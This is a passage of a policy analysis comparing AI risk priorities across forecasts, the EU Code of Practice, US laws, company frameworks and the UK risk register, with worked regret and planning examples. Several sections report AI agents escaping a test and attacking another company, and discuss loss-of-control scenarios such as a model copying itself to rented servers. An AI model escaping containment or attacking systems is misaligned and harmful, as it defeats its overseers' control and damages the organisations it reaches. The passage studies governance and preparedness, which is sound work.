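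Even so, estimating unforeseen risks is better than leaving them out. The estimate justifies some spending on early warning and spare capacity, which could help in many kinds of emergency, but not giving these risks priority. Ord's central estimate for misaligned AI is three times as high, and researchers know far more about how to work on it, so a pound spent there probably removes a larger fraction of the risk. If it does, it reduces risk by more than three times as much as a pound spent on unforeseen dangers.

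### What forecasters think, and how well they have done

People with a record of accurate predictions might judge probabilities better than specialists do. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together subject experts and superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3 per cent, while the superforecasters put it at about 0.4 per cent.

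Saeri and colleagues cite estimates from a forecasting tournament that put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent for the highest risk in their survey. Most of that gap may come from definitions, because the tournament required about 800 million deaths for an event to count as a catastrophe. The researchers also compared their results with an online forecasting question about whether AI would cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. The two broadly agreed, but only to within a factor of ten, so a 20 per cent estimate could really be 2 per cent.

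Superforecasters have a poor record on the speed of AI progress. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, checked the predictions that could be judged by then. In 2022 the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the subject experts 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other tests of AI ability, the superforecasters by more than the experts.

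If danger grows with ability, this is a reason to think the superforecasters underestimated the risk. But someone can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right that society will cope. The institute also found that participants who did better on the short-term questions were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction. So we can't tell from the forecasting record which group to believe about catastrophe.

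The tournament asked mainly about AI as a single source of danger, and its questions did not separate misuse from accidents or competition. Even better forecasters would not have settled which risks should take priority, because they could be right about the total risk without having a view on which part of it to work on.

### Do speculative risks distract from present ones?

Some critics object to ranking future catastrophes at all. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, describe the criticism that debate about losing control of AI diverts money, expertise and regulators' time from harm that is already happening. The critics' examples include the market power of large technology companies, society's dependence on privately owned infrastructure, and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups.

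Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that covered infrastructure, politics or corporate power. They recommend paying less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how society uses AI now.

This criticism supports Kilian's argument about structural risks, because the harms the critics want to put first concern power and dependence and are therefore largely structural. It undermines the argument about over-the-horizon risks, because these are speculative almost by definition and the critics would object to spending much on them. Someone who accepts the critics' case would fund competition lawyers before scenario exercises.

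The review shows what a set of academic papers left out, but not that anybody lost funding. Speculative harms can also become real. When the researchers collected their papers in September 2024, AI agents escaping from a test and attacking another company would have looked speculative, but it happened less than two years later. Some critics would have seen earlier spending on containment as a distraction, but it might have prevented the attack.

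The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one version of the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed different groups headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. People remained more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw.

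The survey results are good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry. But participants read only a few headlines, which is different from years of news coverage, and it is easier for a person to worry about two risks than for a regulator to fund work on both. If a ministry's ten AI specialists spend the year on extinction scenarios, they can't work on discrimination cases. To find out whether catastrophic risk takes resources from other problems, researchers would need to compare budgets and staff time at organisations that took it up with those at similar organisations that didn't.

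## What laws and company policies put first

Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues placed two structural risks, power centralisation and competition between developers, among the five most severe. EU guidance includes neither on the short list of dangers that every leading developer must assess, and the main American laws on advanced AI omit both. Lawmakers may have judged that misuse and accidents matter more. They may also have started with the dangers that are easiest to write rules about, in which case their choices are poor evidence of where more effort would do good.

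### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can meet these duties by following a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. Independent experts led the drafting of its safety chapter, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties.

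Every company that signs must assess four dangers:

- *Weapons*: a model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents more likely or more harmful.
- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Cyber offence*: a model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- *Harmful manipulation*: a model helps to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

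These risks are mostly misuse, apart from loss of control, which counts as an accident in this debate. For each risk, the company has to define measurable levels of danger based on what its models can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

Structural risks get weaker treatment. Companies must also look for other serious risks, and the Code's examples include risks to economic security and democratic processes, and concentration of power. But each company decides whether any of these applies to its model. To qualify, a risk must be specific to the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through products built on those models. A company could argue that job losses don't qualify, because older and cheaper models also replace workers. It would also have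 to judge whether its own growing power was a danger, and few companies are likely to decide that it is.

The Code does leave some room for a company that is willing to do more. If measurable levels don't suit one of these additional risks, the company may use other criteria, and it may rate a risk as "moderate" instead of giving a number. The Code also lists the balance between attack and defence, and a model's interactions with other AI systems, as possible sources of risk. Listing them this way is close to what Clarke and Whittlestone recommended, since companies would consider structure when they examine a danger such as cyberattacks, instead of treating it as a separate danger.

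Over-the-horizon risks are harder to fit into the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the chapter is concerned with "a range of foreseeable harms". The Code does require open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but this might reveal only a surprising ability in a model, not a surprising effect on society. When the Code came out, the experts who had led the drafting complained that it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier" at the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules. They asked for a foresight unit, which would cost little compared with the 200 staff they wanted for enforcing the Act as a whole.

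### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

The Code calls its four dangers "systemic risks". In EU law, the term refers to the scale of a danger and its connection with the most capable models, whatever the cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead uses it for broad effects on society, namely effects on the labour market and human autonomy.

A terrorist attack with an AI-designed weapon would therefore be a systemic risk under the Code, but Bengio and colleagues would call it malicious use. Their report counts mass unemployment as a systemic risk, but a company might never have to assess it under the Code. The Code's list is closer to the reverse of Kilian's priorities, although anyone who reads that Europe regulates "systemic risk" could easily conclude that it has adopted them.

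### American laws and company policies

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control. The single-incident requirement excludes nearly all harm that builds up slowly, however large the total.

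*Frontier AI Auditing* compares this law and New York's similar RAISE Act with the EU Code and with the policies of companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, as they stood in January 2026:

| Risk | Company policies | SB 53 and RAISE | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Partly covered | Partly covered | Fully covered |
| Unintended behaviour | Partly covered | Partly covered | Fully covered |
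| Theft of models and data, and sabotage | Fully covered | Fully covered | Fully covered |
| Emergent social phenomena | Partly covered | Not covered | Partly covered |

"Emergent social phenomena" are harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or delusions the chatbot encourages. The table has no row for structural risks, which the paper says are "not a design target" of its list. The paper's examples of these risks are people losing skills they leave to AI, the transformation of the economy, and society coping worse with power cuts because so much depends on AI.

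General laws can cover risks that AI laws leave out. SB 53 and RAISE don't cover chatbots that encourage delusions, but eight other states sued OpenAI over them in October under ordinary consumer protection law. Counting only the risks that appear in AI laws therefore exaggerates how much governments neglect the rest.

The companies' own policies show more clearly what keeps a risk off the list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of model capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a capability must create a risk that passes five tests:

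1. There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Evaluations can measure capabilities that closely track the danger.
3. The harm could be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. The harm would not be possible with the tools available in 2021.
5. The harm would be felt immediately, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

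Gradual disempowerment might pass the severity test, and the last test too if it proved permanent, but nobody has an evaluation that measures how much a particular model contributes to it. The tests don't apply to race dynamics, because a race isn't something a model can do. The nearest match is self-improvement, which OpenAI tracks partly because very rapid progress could outpace the company's oversight.

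These policies change quickly, usually in response to what models can do. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August after its Astra model approached the most serious cybersecurity level. OpenAI was still using the framework's levels on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the most serious level. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still described the safeguards on its released models as protection against misuse and misalignment. Anthropic's policy also deals with catastrophic risks from its models, although the company's promise to delay a model depends partly on competition.

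The law can lead a company to cover more risks in its frameworks. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI decided in 2025 to deal with persuasion outside that framework, through measures such as restrictions on political campaigning. In May 2026, however, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet the EU Code and California's law. It covers the same four risks as the Code: cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore has to explain its approach to persuasion to a regulator, although this doesn't prove that it now does more about it. Someone who wants developers to assess concentration of power might achieve more by getting it added to the Code than by lobbying each company. The experts who led the drafting suggested revising the Code about every two years, so a revision could come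 in 2027.

### Why structural risks are missing

The best reason for leaving structural risks out is that one developer cannot control the outcome. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, DeepMind's April 2025 plan, defines them as harms that no change to one person's behaviour, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented. It leaves them out partly because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions that a company can't create. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly covers only harms that an auditor can link directly to what a company did or failed to do.

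DeepMind's definition of structural risk is narrow. It excludes the Uber crash, because leaving the emergency brake on would have prevented it. Yet Allan Dafoe, who worked on DeepMind's plan, used that crash in 2019 to explain structural risk. Developers could therefore still prevent much of what Kilian calls structural at the last step, even if they can't remove the pressure behind it. DeepMind adds that some technical work also helps with structural risks. For example, if developers can train models to follow any set of aims, regulators can require aims that would be hard to write as precise rules.

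*Frontier AI Auditing* checks its list of categories against the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents. The categories covered every entry except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm. This result is less reassuring than it seems because the database, like other incident counts, would miss a slow change in who holds power.

A more practical obstacle is that hard-to-foresee risks are difficult to measure. A developer can test whether a model finds software flaws and hold back its release if it does. No comparable test shows whether a model will make two governments trust each other less, and the effect would depend more on the governments than on the model. Without a test, companies could comply with a rule by writing a few paragraphs of reassurance and changing nothing else.

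However, a threshold doesn't have to apply to a product. Competition authorities measure markets by adding up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. If five AI developers each had a fifth of a market, the total would be

5 × 20² = 2,000

If two of them merged, it would be

40² + 3 × 20² = 2,800

Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, regulators presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the sum of squared market shares by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. This merger would raise the sum by 800. Regulators could try to block it without showing that either company had made an unsafe model.

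Liability is also hard to apply because it requires a responsible party. If several developers race and a disaster follows, each can argue that the others would have caused it anyway. Courts have sometimes dealt with similar problems. In 1980 California's Supreme Court allowed a woman to sue several makers of a drug her mother had taken, although she couldn't identify which company had made the pills. The court divided responsibility by market share. But she had a recognisable injury, and the companies had sold the same drug. It would be hard to sue over a general loss of trust, or to work out each developer's share of it.

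### Tools that do not depend on developers

These are good reasons to keep structural risks out of a company's safety policy, but much weaker reasons for governments to do nothing, because governments have tools that don't depend on any developer accepting blame. The companies seem to divide the work in much the same way. The policy agenda OpenAI (2026) published in June includes workforce and economic transition, which its *Preparedness Framework* does not track.

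Labour policy is the clearest case where a government can act before economists agree on the cause of a harm. Research by the Bank of Korea, which Qiao and colleagues cite, found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of those jobs, or 94 per cent, while employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries. The bank could not separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as changes in how firms hire. A court would have trouble making a developer pay on that evidence, but a young person can receive unemployment benefit or retraining without proving what caused the job loss.

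Competition policy works against concentrated power, but it can conflict with efforts to slow a race. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, fewer teams often make a race safer, and merging projects is one way to reduce hostility. The merger in the example might therefore make development more careful but give one company too much power. An agreement between rivals to develop more slowly can also look like a cartel, so competition authorities might have to approve it. Someone who puts structural risk first still has to decide which structural risk, since money spent on reducing one can make another worse.

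Only governments can deal with military competition. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used solely for military or national security purposes, so even a much longer Code would not stop two states from using AI to search for each other's nuclear launchers. Kilian's claim is about international security, so this is a large omission. Treaties are the obvious way to fill it, and their absence from developers' rules doesn't mean they matter less. But they are hard to negotiate, which is still a reason not to put most of the next budget into them.

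### Different responses for different situations

The World Internet Conference's report, by Qiao and colleagues, puts misuse, information integrity and critical systems ahead of structural effects, whose current harm it describes as limited but accumulating. It finds that the evidence for catastrophic and existential risks comes mainly from tests of models and expert judgement, although the consequences could be severe.

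Even so, Qiao and colleagues don't recommend one order of priority for every decision. They choose a response by asking how urgent a situation is and how far-reaching its consequences could be:

| | Fairly local consequences | Potentially widespread consequences |
|---|---|---|
| More urgent | Contain the harm quickly | Set up safeguards before deployment |
| Less urgent | Manage routinely and review | Monitor over the long term and adjust early |

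Risks of the same kind can end up in different cells. Fraud with a faked voice and help with a biological weapon are both misuse, but platforms can warn people about the fraud while it is spreading, whereas developers have to test for the weapon knowledge before releasing the model. The report recommends tracking effects on jobs across occupations and groups, then adjusting training and support for people who change jobs. Its strictest advice is that developers approach progress towards superintelligence cautiously until they have established adequate safety and control.

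This scheme is more useful than a single ranking, and it is more favorable to Kilian's argument than the report's list of pressing concerns. Qiao and colleagues measure urgency partly by how much time is left for effective action, so a distant harm with a slow remedy can be urgent, and monitoring alone would be the wrong response to it. However, the report sets no numerical thresholds for urgency, so two ministries could put the same risk in different cells and both claim to follow the scheme.

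Its categories also hide some structural risk among the supposedly more pressing kinds. Under critical systems, for instance, Qiao and colleagues discuss banks that depend on the same few suppliers of chips, cloud computing and AI models. If one supplier failed, many banks could be in trouble at once. The failure might be an accident, but market concentration would make the damage widespread.

The report's review of 24 countries shows more clearly where work is missing than its list of concerns does. Most have set up institutions and assigned responsibility for AI, but they are weaker at testing models and checking whether companies comply. Fewer than 30 per cent have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and emergency response is also lagging. A country in this position could put its next funding into incident reporting whichever kind of risk it puts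 first, because officials need to know about faulty models, criminal attacks and companies that cut corners.

### The first test of the EU's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost much more.

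The first case concerns accidents. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about break-ins by their agents, including whether the agents had affected any organisations in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal investigations could open in December or January, but the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

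The Commission may not have the power to act, because the AI Act exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code partly supports that view, because it calls for safety measures throughout a model's life, including before it goes on sale. But the Code is voluntary, so it can't extend the Commission's powers beyond those in the Act.

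The outcome affects the race between developers as well as containment. When a rule binds everyone who sells in Europe, a company loses less ground to competitors by isolating its tests properly. The Act can therefore change developers' incentives even though competition isn't among the Code's four risks. But if the research exemption covers these tests, a developer could still gain time by skipping precautions before release, which is when the agents got out.

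## The UK risk register and planning without agreed probabilities

A government that regulates AI developers still needs plans for the harm its rules fail to prevent, and it can't prepare equally for everything. Officials usually rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. Critics call this predict-then-act planning. It works fairly well for river floods, which have long records, but badly when nobody can agree on the likelihoods, as with most risks from AI. Britain's preparations for a pandemic went wrong even though officials had ranked a pandemic as the top risk.

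### Preparing for the wrong disease

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that pandemic influenza led the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. In the 2017 edition, officials gave influenza and new infectious diseases the same likelihood score, four out of five, but expected influenza to kill far more people. According to *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee, 2021), they estimated that an influenza pandemic might make half the population ill and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. A new disease, such as a novel coronavirus, might make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. COVID-19 killed more than 100,000 people in the UK within about a year.

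The plans followed the prediction too closely. Sam Hilton, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, examined them for the committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*. He found that the health department's influenza strategy contained little about slowing the spread of a disease, apart from possibly closing schools and isolating the sick. It did not cover lockdowns. Mengesha and colleagues add that the preparations did not allow for people who spread the virus without symptoms. The country also could not test widely, and community testing stopped in March 2020. A large testing system would have helped against many new diseases, so officials could have built one without knowing which disease was coming.

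Poor prediction was only part of the problem. In 2016 the government held an exercise called Alice, which simulated a large outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. Its lessons covered quarantine, protective equipment and community testing. A larger influenza exercise that year, Cygnus, found that the country's plans were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. One participant told the Lords committee that the EU referendum and Brexit had left a "lack of will" to act on the lessons. Officials had rehearsed something close to the right scenario four years before Covid-19, so better scenarios alone would not have been enough. OpenAI's staff were in a similar position in July 2026, when they had already seen the agents' message board.

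The worst case in the government's pandemic planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

### Where AI sits on the register

The register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. Mengesha and colleagues write that this assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any risk with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. More recent official documents support only part of that description.

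According to Hilton, officials shortened the assessment's outlook from five years to two in 2019. Sir Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the Lords committee: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The committee asked for a five-year outlook, plus a 15-year assessment of slow-building, unlikely and especially serious risks. In the *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers agreed to look up to five years ahead where they could, except for malicious risks, because they considered the uncertainty "unacceptably high" beyond two years. Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023) records that a minister agreed in the Lords in January 2023 that the main focus was still the next five years.

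The same division remains in the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Officials assess accidents and natural hazards over five years, and malicious acts such as cyberattacks over two. The government's reason for the shorter period makes sense for a forecast, since nobody can usefully score the chance of a particular attack in 2031. It makes less sense for preparation, because officials look least far ahead where they are least certain, and some defences take more than two years to build.

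The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents would be hard to classify as either a malicious risk or an accident, because the agents attacked a company without any person intending it. For malicious risks, the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 register, combines the attackers' intent and ability with the vulnerability of their targets. For accidents, officials rely on data, modelling and expert analysis. The latest register, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

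The floor of 1 in 100,000 comes from Hilton's evidence about the older assessment. The published 2026 scale shows no such floor, and its lowest band covers anything below 0.2 per cent. Even if the floor still applied, it would exclude few of the AI risks in this debate. Most of the catastrophe estimates from Saeri and colleagues' experts were far above it, and even Ord's estimate for unforeseen catastrophes works out at roughly 1 in 3,000 a year. Unforeseen risks are missing from the register mainly because nobody can write a scenario for them.

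The impact scale is a more serious limitation. In the version Hilton described, any event with more than 1,000 deaths or £10 billion in losses got the top score of five. If the scale had continued in the same steps, COVID-19 would have scored seven or eight. The current scale also stops at five. A planner who compares only the scores could therefore treat a disaster that kills 2,000 people as equal to one that kills two million.

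The distinction that matters most for AI is between acute and chronic risks. An acute risk is a sudden event, such as a flood, that needs an emergency response. A chronic risk gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, and the government puts AI in this group. It assesses chronic risks separately, and the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them. Its table of contents includes the dominance of global technology companies, so officials recognise at least one of the structural risks in this debate.

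In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include loss of control over AI. The Cabinet Office replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the 2025 edition mentioned AI as a chronic risk, and that the science department kept a separate AI risk register with loss-of-control scenarios. The July guide's list of new entries includes digital failures, a cyberattack on the water supply and interference in democracy, but not loss of control over AI.

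Britain also prepares for some emergencies it cannot predict. Departments must show how chronic risks, including AI, could make acute emergencies worse. The government also plans for consequences that many emergencies share, such as a loss of electricity or water, whatever the cause. In 2026 officials assessed 23 response capabilities (things a government can do in a crisis), and for the first time a dedicated team challenged that assessment. Officials are also reviewing the methods of the national risk assessment, including whether to consider several scenarios for each risk, and plan to introduce changes from 2027.

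These general preparations would help with some AI emergencies. Backup generators are useful after an attack on the power grid, whether or not the attackers used AI, but they do nothing to stop an AI system that is still attacking from a data centre in another country.

### How robust decision making works

Robust decision making is a way to choose between plans when people can't agree on the probabilities. Planners test each plan against many possible futures and look for one that does acceptably in most of them. The process has six steps:

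1. List the plans that the organisation could afford.
2. Describe a wide range of futures that differ in the things people disagree about, without trying to pick the likeliest.
3. Estimate how each plan would turn out in each future.
4. Calculate each plan's regret in each future, which is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future.
5. Find the futures in which a promising plan does badly, and work out what they have in common.
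6. Change the plan to deal with that weakness, test it again, and agree on warning signs that would lead to a change of course.

Climate policy provides a worked example. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, combined published models of the climate and the economy into 100 different versions. They found the best policy for each version, then tested every policy in every version. The policy with the smallest maximum regret cut net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050. When the researchers instead treated all 100 versions as equally likely and chose the policy with the best average result, emissions reached net zero nearly 30 years later.

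The two methods gave different results because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little. In some versions of the model, warming permanently slows economic growth, and a policy that cuts emissions slowly does terribly. Those versions have much more influence on a rule based on maximum regret than on an average.

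Rennels and colleagues also ranked the policies by average regret, because a rule that gives so much weight to the worst case can look too cautious. The top-ranked policy was nearly the same under both rules until 2050.

AI planners can't copy this method directly. Climate researchers have equations, though disputed ones, that link emissions to temperatures and temperatures to economic losses. Nobody has comparable equations for how a treaty or a monitoring rule would change the damage from AI, so the third step relies on judgement. Kilian's proposed index and simulations might eventually help, but they are untested.

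### Three plans and three futures

An invented example shows how the choice of rule affects AI policy. Suppose a government can afford only one of three plans. Targeted defence protects likely victims against cyberattacks. Measures against racing reduce the pressure on developers to release systems too early. General response capacity pays for staff, legal powers and exercises that could help in many kinds of emergency.

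The future might bring a large cyberattack, a rushed deployment that goes wrong, or a harm that nobody has listed. The table gives the loss under each plan, with the regret in brackets.

| | Cyberattack | Rushed deployment | Unlisted harm | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted defence | 20 (0) | 80 (50) | 90 (50) | 50 |
| Measures against racing | 70 (50) | 30 (0) | 60 (20) | 50 |
| General response capacity | 45 (25) | 45 (15) | 40 (0) | 25 |

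If a cyberattack comes, for example, targeted defence is the best plan, with a loss of 20. General capacity has a loss of 45, so its regret is 25. That is its highest regret across the three futures, while each of the other plans could leave the government 50 units worse off than the best plan would have. A government that wants to minimise its maximum regret would choose general capacity.

A government that trusts its probabilities would compare expected losses instead. Let p be the probability of the cyberattack, and suppose that the other two futures are equally likely. The expected losses are

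targeted defence: 20p + 85(1 − p) = 85 − 65p

measures against racing: 70p + 45(1 − p) = 45 + 25p

general capacity: 45p + 42.5(1 − p) = 42.5 + 2.5p

Targeted defence has the lowest expected loss when p is above 42.5 / 67.5, or about 63 per cent, and general capacity has the lowest below that. Measures against racing never have the lowest expected loss on these assumptions, but they would if the rushed deployment had a probability above 60 per cent and the other two futures were equally likely. Someone confident of Kilian's diagnosis should therefore back measures against racing, and someone just as confident that criminals will strike first should back targeted defence. General capacity suits a government that can't tell which of them is right.

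The advantage of general capacity depends on how well it works. Suppose staff with general training are slow to deal with a real cyberattack, so the loss in that future is 70 instead of 45. The regret in that future then rises from 25 to 50, and all three plans have the same maximum regret. General capacity still has a slightly lower average regret than measures against racing, at about 22 against 23, but that difference is too small to decide a national policy. With the higher loss, targeted defence also becomes the better choice at a probability of about 46 per cent.

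The government could also split its budget. If losses change in proportion to spending, putting a sixth into targeted defence and the rest into general capacity lowers the maximum regret from 25 to about 21. Real programmes rarely scale this way. A sixth of a security team, for example, may be too small to protect anyone. Still, a country that already has some general capacity may do better by strengthening its weakest area than by adding more general capacity.

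### Working out what a government must be able to do

The term "general response capacity" is vague without a list of what it includes. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues tried out a method for drawing up such a list and ranking its items. The method adapts capability-based planning, which armed forces and emergency planners use to decide what they must be able to do across many situations.

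One example is an unreleased AI model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Without knowing how likely this is, the government can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and whether anyone could legally make the cloud company shut the model down. If nobody could do one of these things, the government has found a gap.

The researchers chose four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats involving AI, and cyber threats involving AI. They varied the scenarios in each class along three yes-or-no dimensions. For cyber threats, these were whether someone intended the outcome, whether access to the AI capability was concentrated or widespread, and whether a human had to approve the decisive action. Three such dimensions should produce eight scenarios per class and 32 in all, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

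The team listed 65 response capabilities, each made up of an action and a target. For example, "contain" and "deployment" together mean cutting off an AI system already in use. The raters considered whether a scenario called for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored how well it would work and how much harm it would do to others. They finished rating only 13 of the 65, and at most two people rated each.

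The researchers then ranked the capabilities by the share of scenarios in which they met a rule. A government can choose the rule that fits its attitude to risk:

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it |
|---|---|
| No-regret | helps at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
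| Load-bearing | helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | does the same in a scenario that threatens humanity's survival |

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under every rule except the decisive-only rule. Under that rule, mobilising institutions counted in only 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems counted in 32 per cent. If there were 28 scenarios, those figures correspond to one and nine. Coordination seems to help a little in almost every scenario, while containment is needed less often but can end a crisis.

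The pilot gives little support to Mengesha and colleagues' hope that a stable ranking would let governments act before they agree on how much risk to accept. Four of the five rules require a capability to help "at least partly", so they had a good chance of giving the same answer whatever the raters thought. The fifth rule, which requires more, gave a different answer. With so few ratings, one person's change of mind could also move a capability several places. The researchers hold the specific ranking "lightly" and recommend a much larger panel of experts.

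Some of the other results bear on Kilian's argument, though they are just as tentative. By the raters' estimates, the gap between what the scenarios called for and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, compared with 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyber threats. If a larger study confirmed this, it would support spending the next preparedness money on accidents and some structural risks, since public health agencies and cybersecurity centres can already deal with part of the misuse risk.

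However, none of the 13 rated capabilities was indispensable in a scenario called "Winning the AGI Race". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly everything people can.) The researchers suggest that they may have missed a useful capability, or that the problem may not call for an emergency response at all. The second explanation seems likely, because an emergency team has nothing obvious to do while two countries race, and it can respond to a disaster only after the race has caused one. General preparedness can't replace negotiations or regulation.

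The pilot also shows how vague general preparation can become. A government could claim to be capable of "mobilising institutions" after setting up a committee. Officials could make this capability testable by requiring, for example, that the duty officer reach a named person at every leading AI company within an hour, including at night. They could then hold unannounced drills and publish how often the officer succeeds. The 2016 exercises suggest that somebody outside the responsible department should also check whether it has fixed the problems a drill reveals.

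Mengesha and colleagues recommend starting with two cheap measures. A government should choose a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis in advance, and check that it has working contacts with AI companies, their suppliers and its allies. But naming a lead institution is not enough. Britain had already made its health department responsible for pandemics, and a witness told the Lords committee that some other departments had then done almost no planning of their own.

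### What companies would do after a failure

AI developers' safety policies have a similar gap. In a March 2026 paper, Mengesha argued that they concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect how companies, governments and others would work together if prevention failed. The policies specify when a company must test a model or hold it back. They give much less guidance on what to do if a model copies itself outside the company but can't improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is.

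Even very good prevention leaves a need for such plans. Suppose that safeguards stop 99 in every 100 potentially serious incidents, independently of one another. The chance that they stop all of 200 such incidents is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

so there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one gets through.

Mengesha thinks companies underinvest in preparing to respond because each company pays the full cost of its own preparation while everyone shares the benefit. A detailed public plan would also limit managers' freedom to decide later what to do. This is a structural explanation in Kilian's sense.

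The break-in at Hugging Face shows how poor coordination can delay an investigation. With a shared procedure for comparing evidence, investigators might have traced the intrusion to OpenAI's agents several days sooner, though this would not have prevented the attack.

Mengesha proposes a public registry. A government body would publish scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The body would look for gaps and conflicts, such as two companies that each expect the other to warn the public. A company with a good plan could get lighter regulation or access to public computing power. A company could also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when the conditions in its plan were met.

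Other industries already have parts of such a system. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard scale for nuclear incidents lets officials in different countries quickly understand how serious an event is. AI companies and governments have had much less practice working together, and Mengesha warns that they may not have decades to learn from accidents.

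Mengesha accepts that prevention still matters most when the danger is human extinction, because nobody would be left to respond. For smaller disasters, extra money may reduce harm more if it is spent on response. In an invented example, existing safeguards let through 10 units of expected harm a year. Spending another million pounds on the safeguards might prevent 1 of those units. A response team costing the same amount would prevent 3 units if it could cut the damage from every incident by 30 per cent. Prevention would be the better use of the money if the safeguards were new and still had obvious faults, as OpenAI's did in July.

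### Who chooses the futures?

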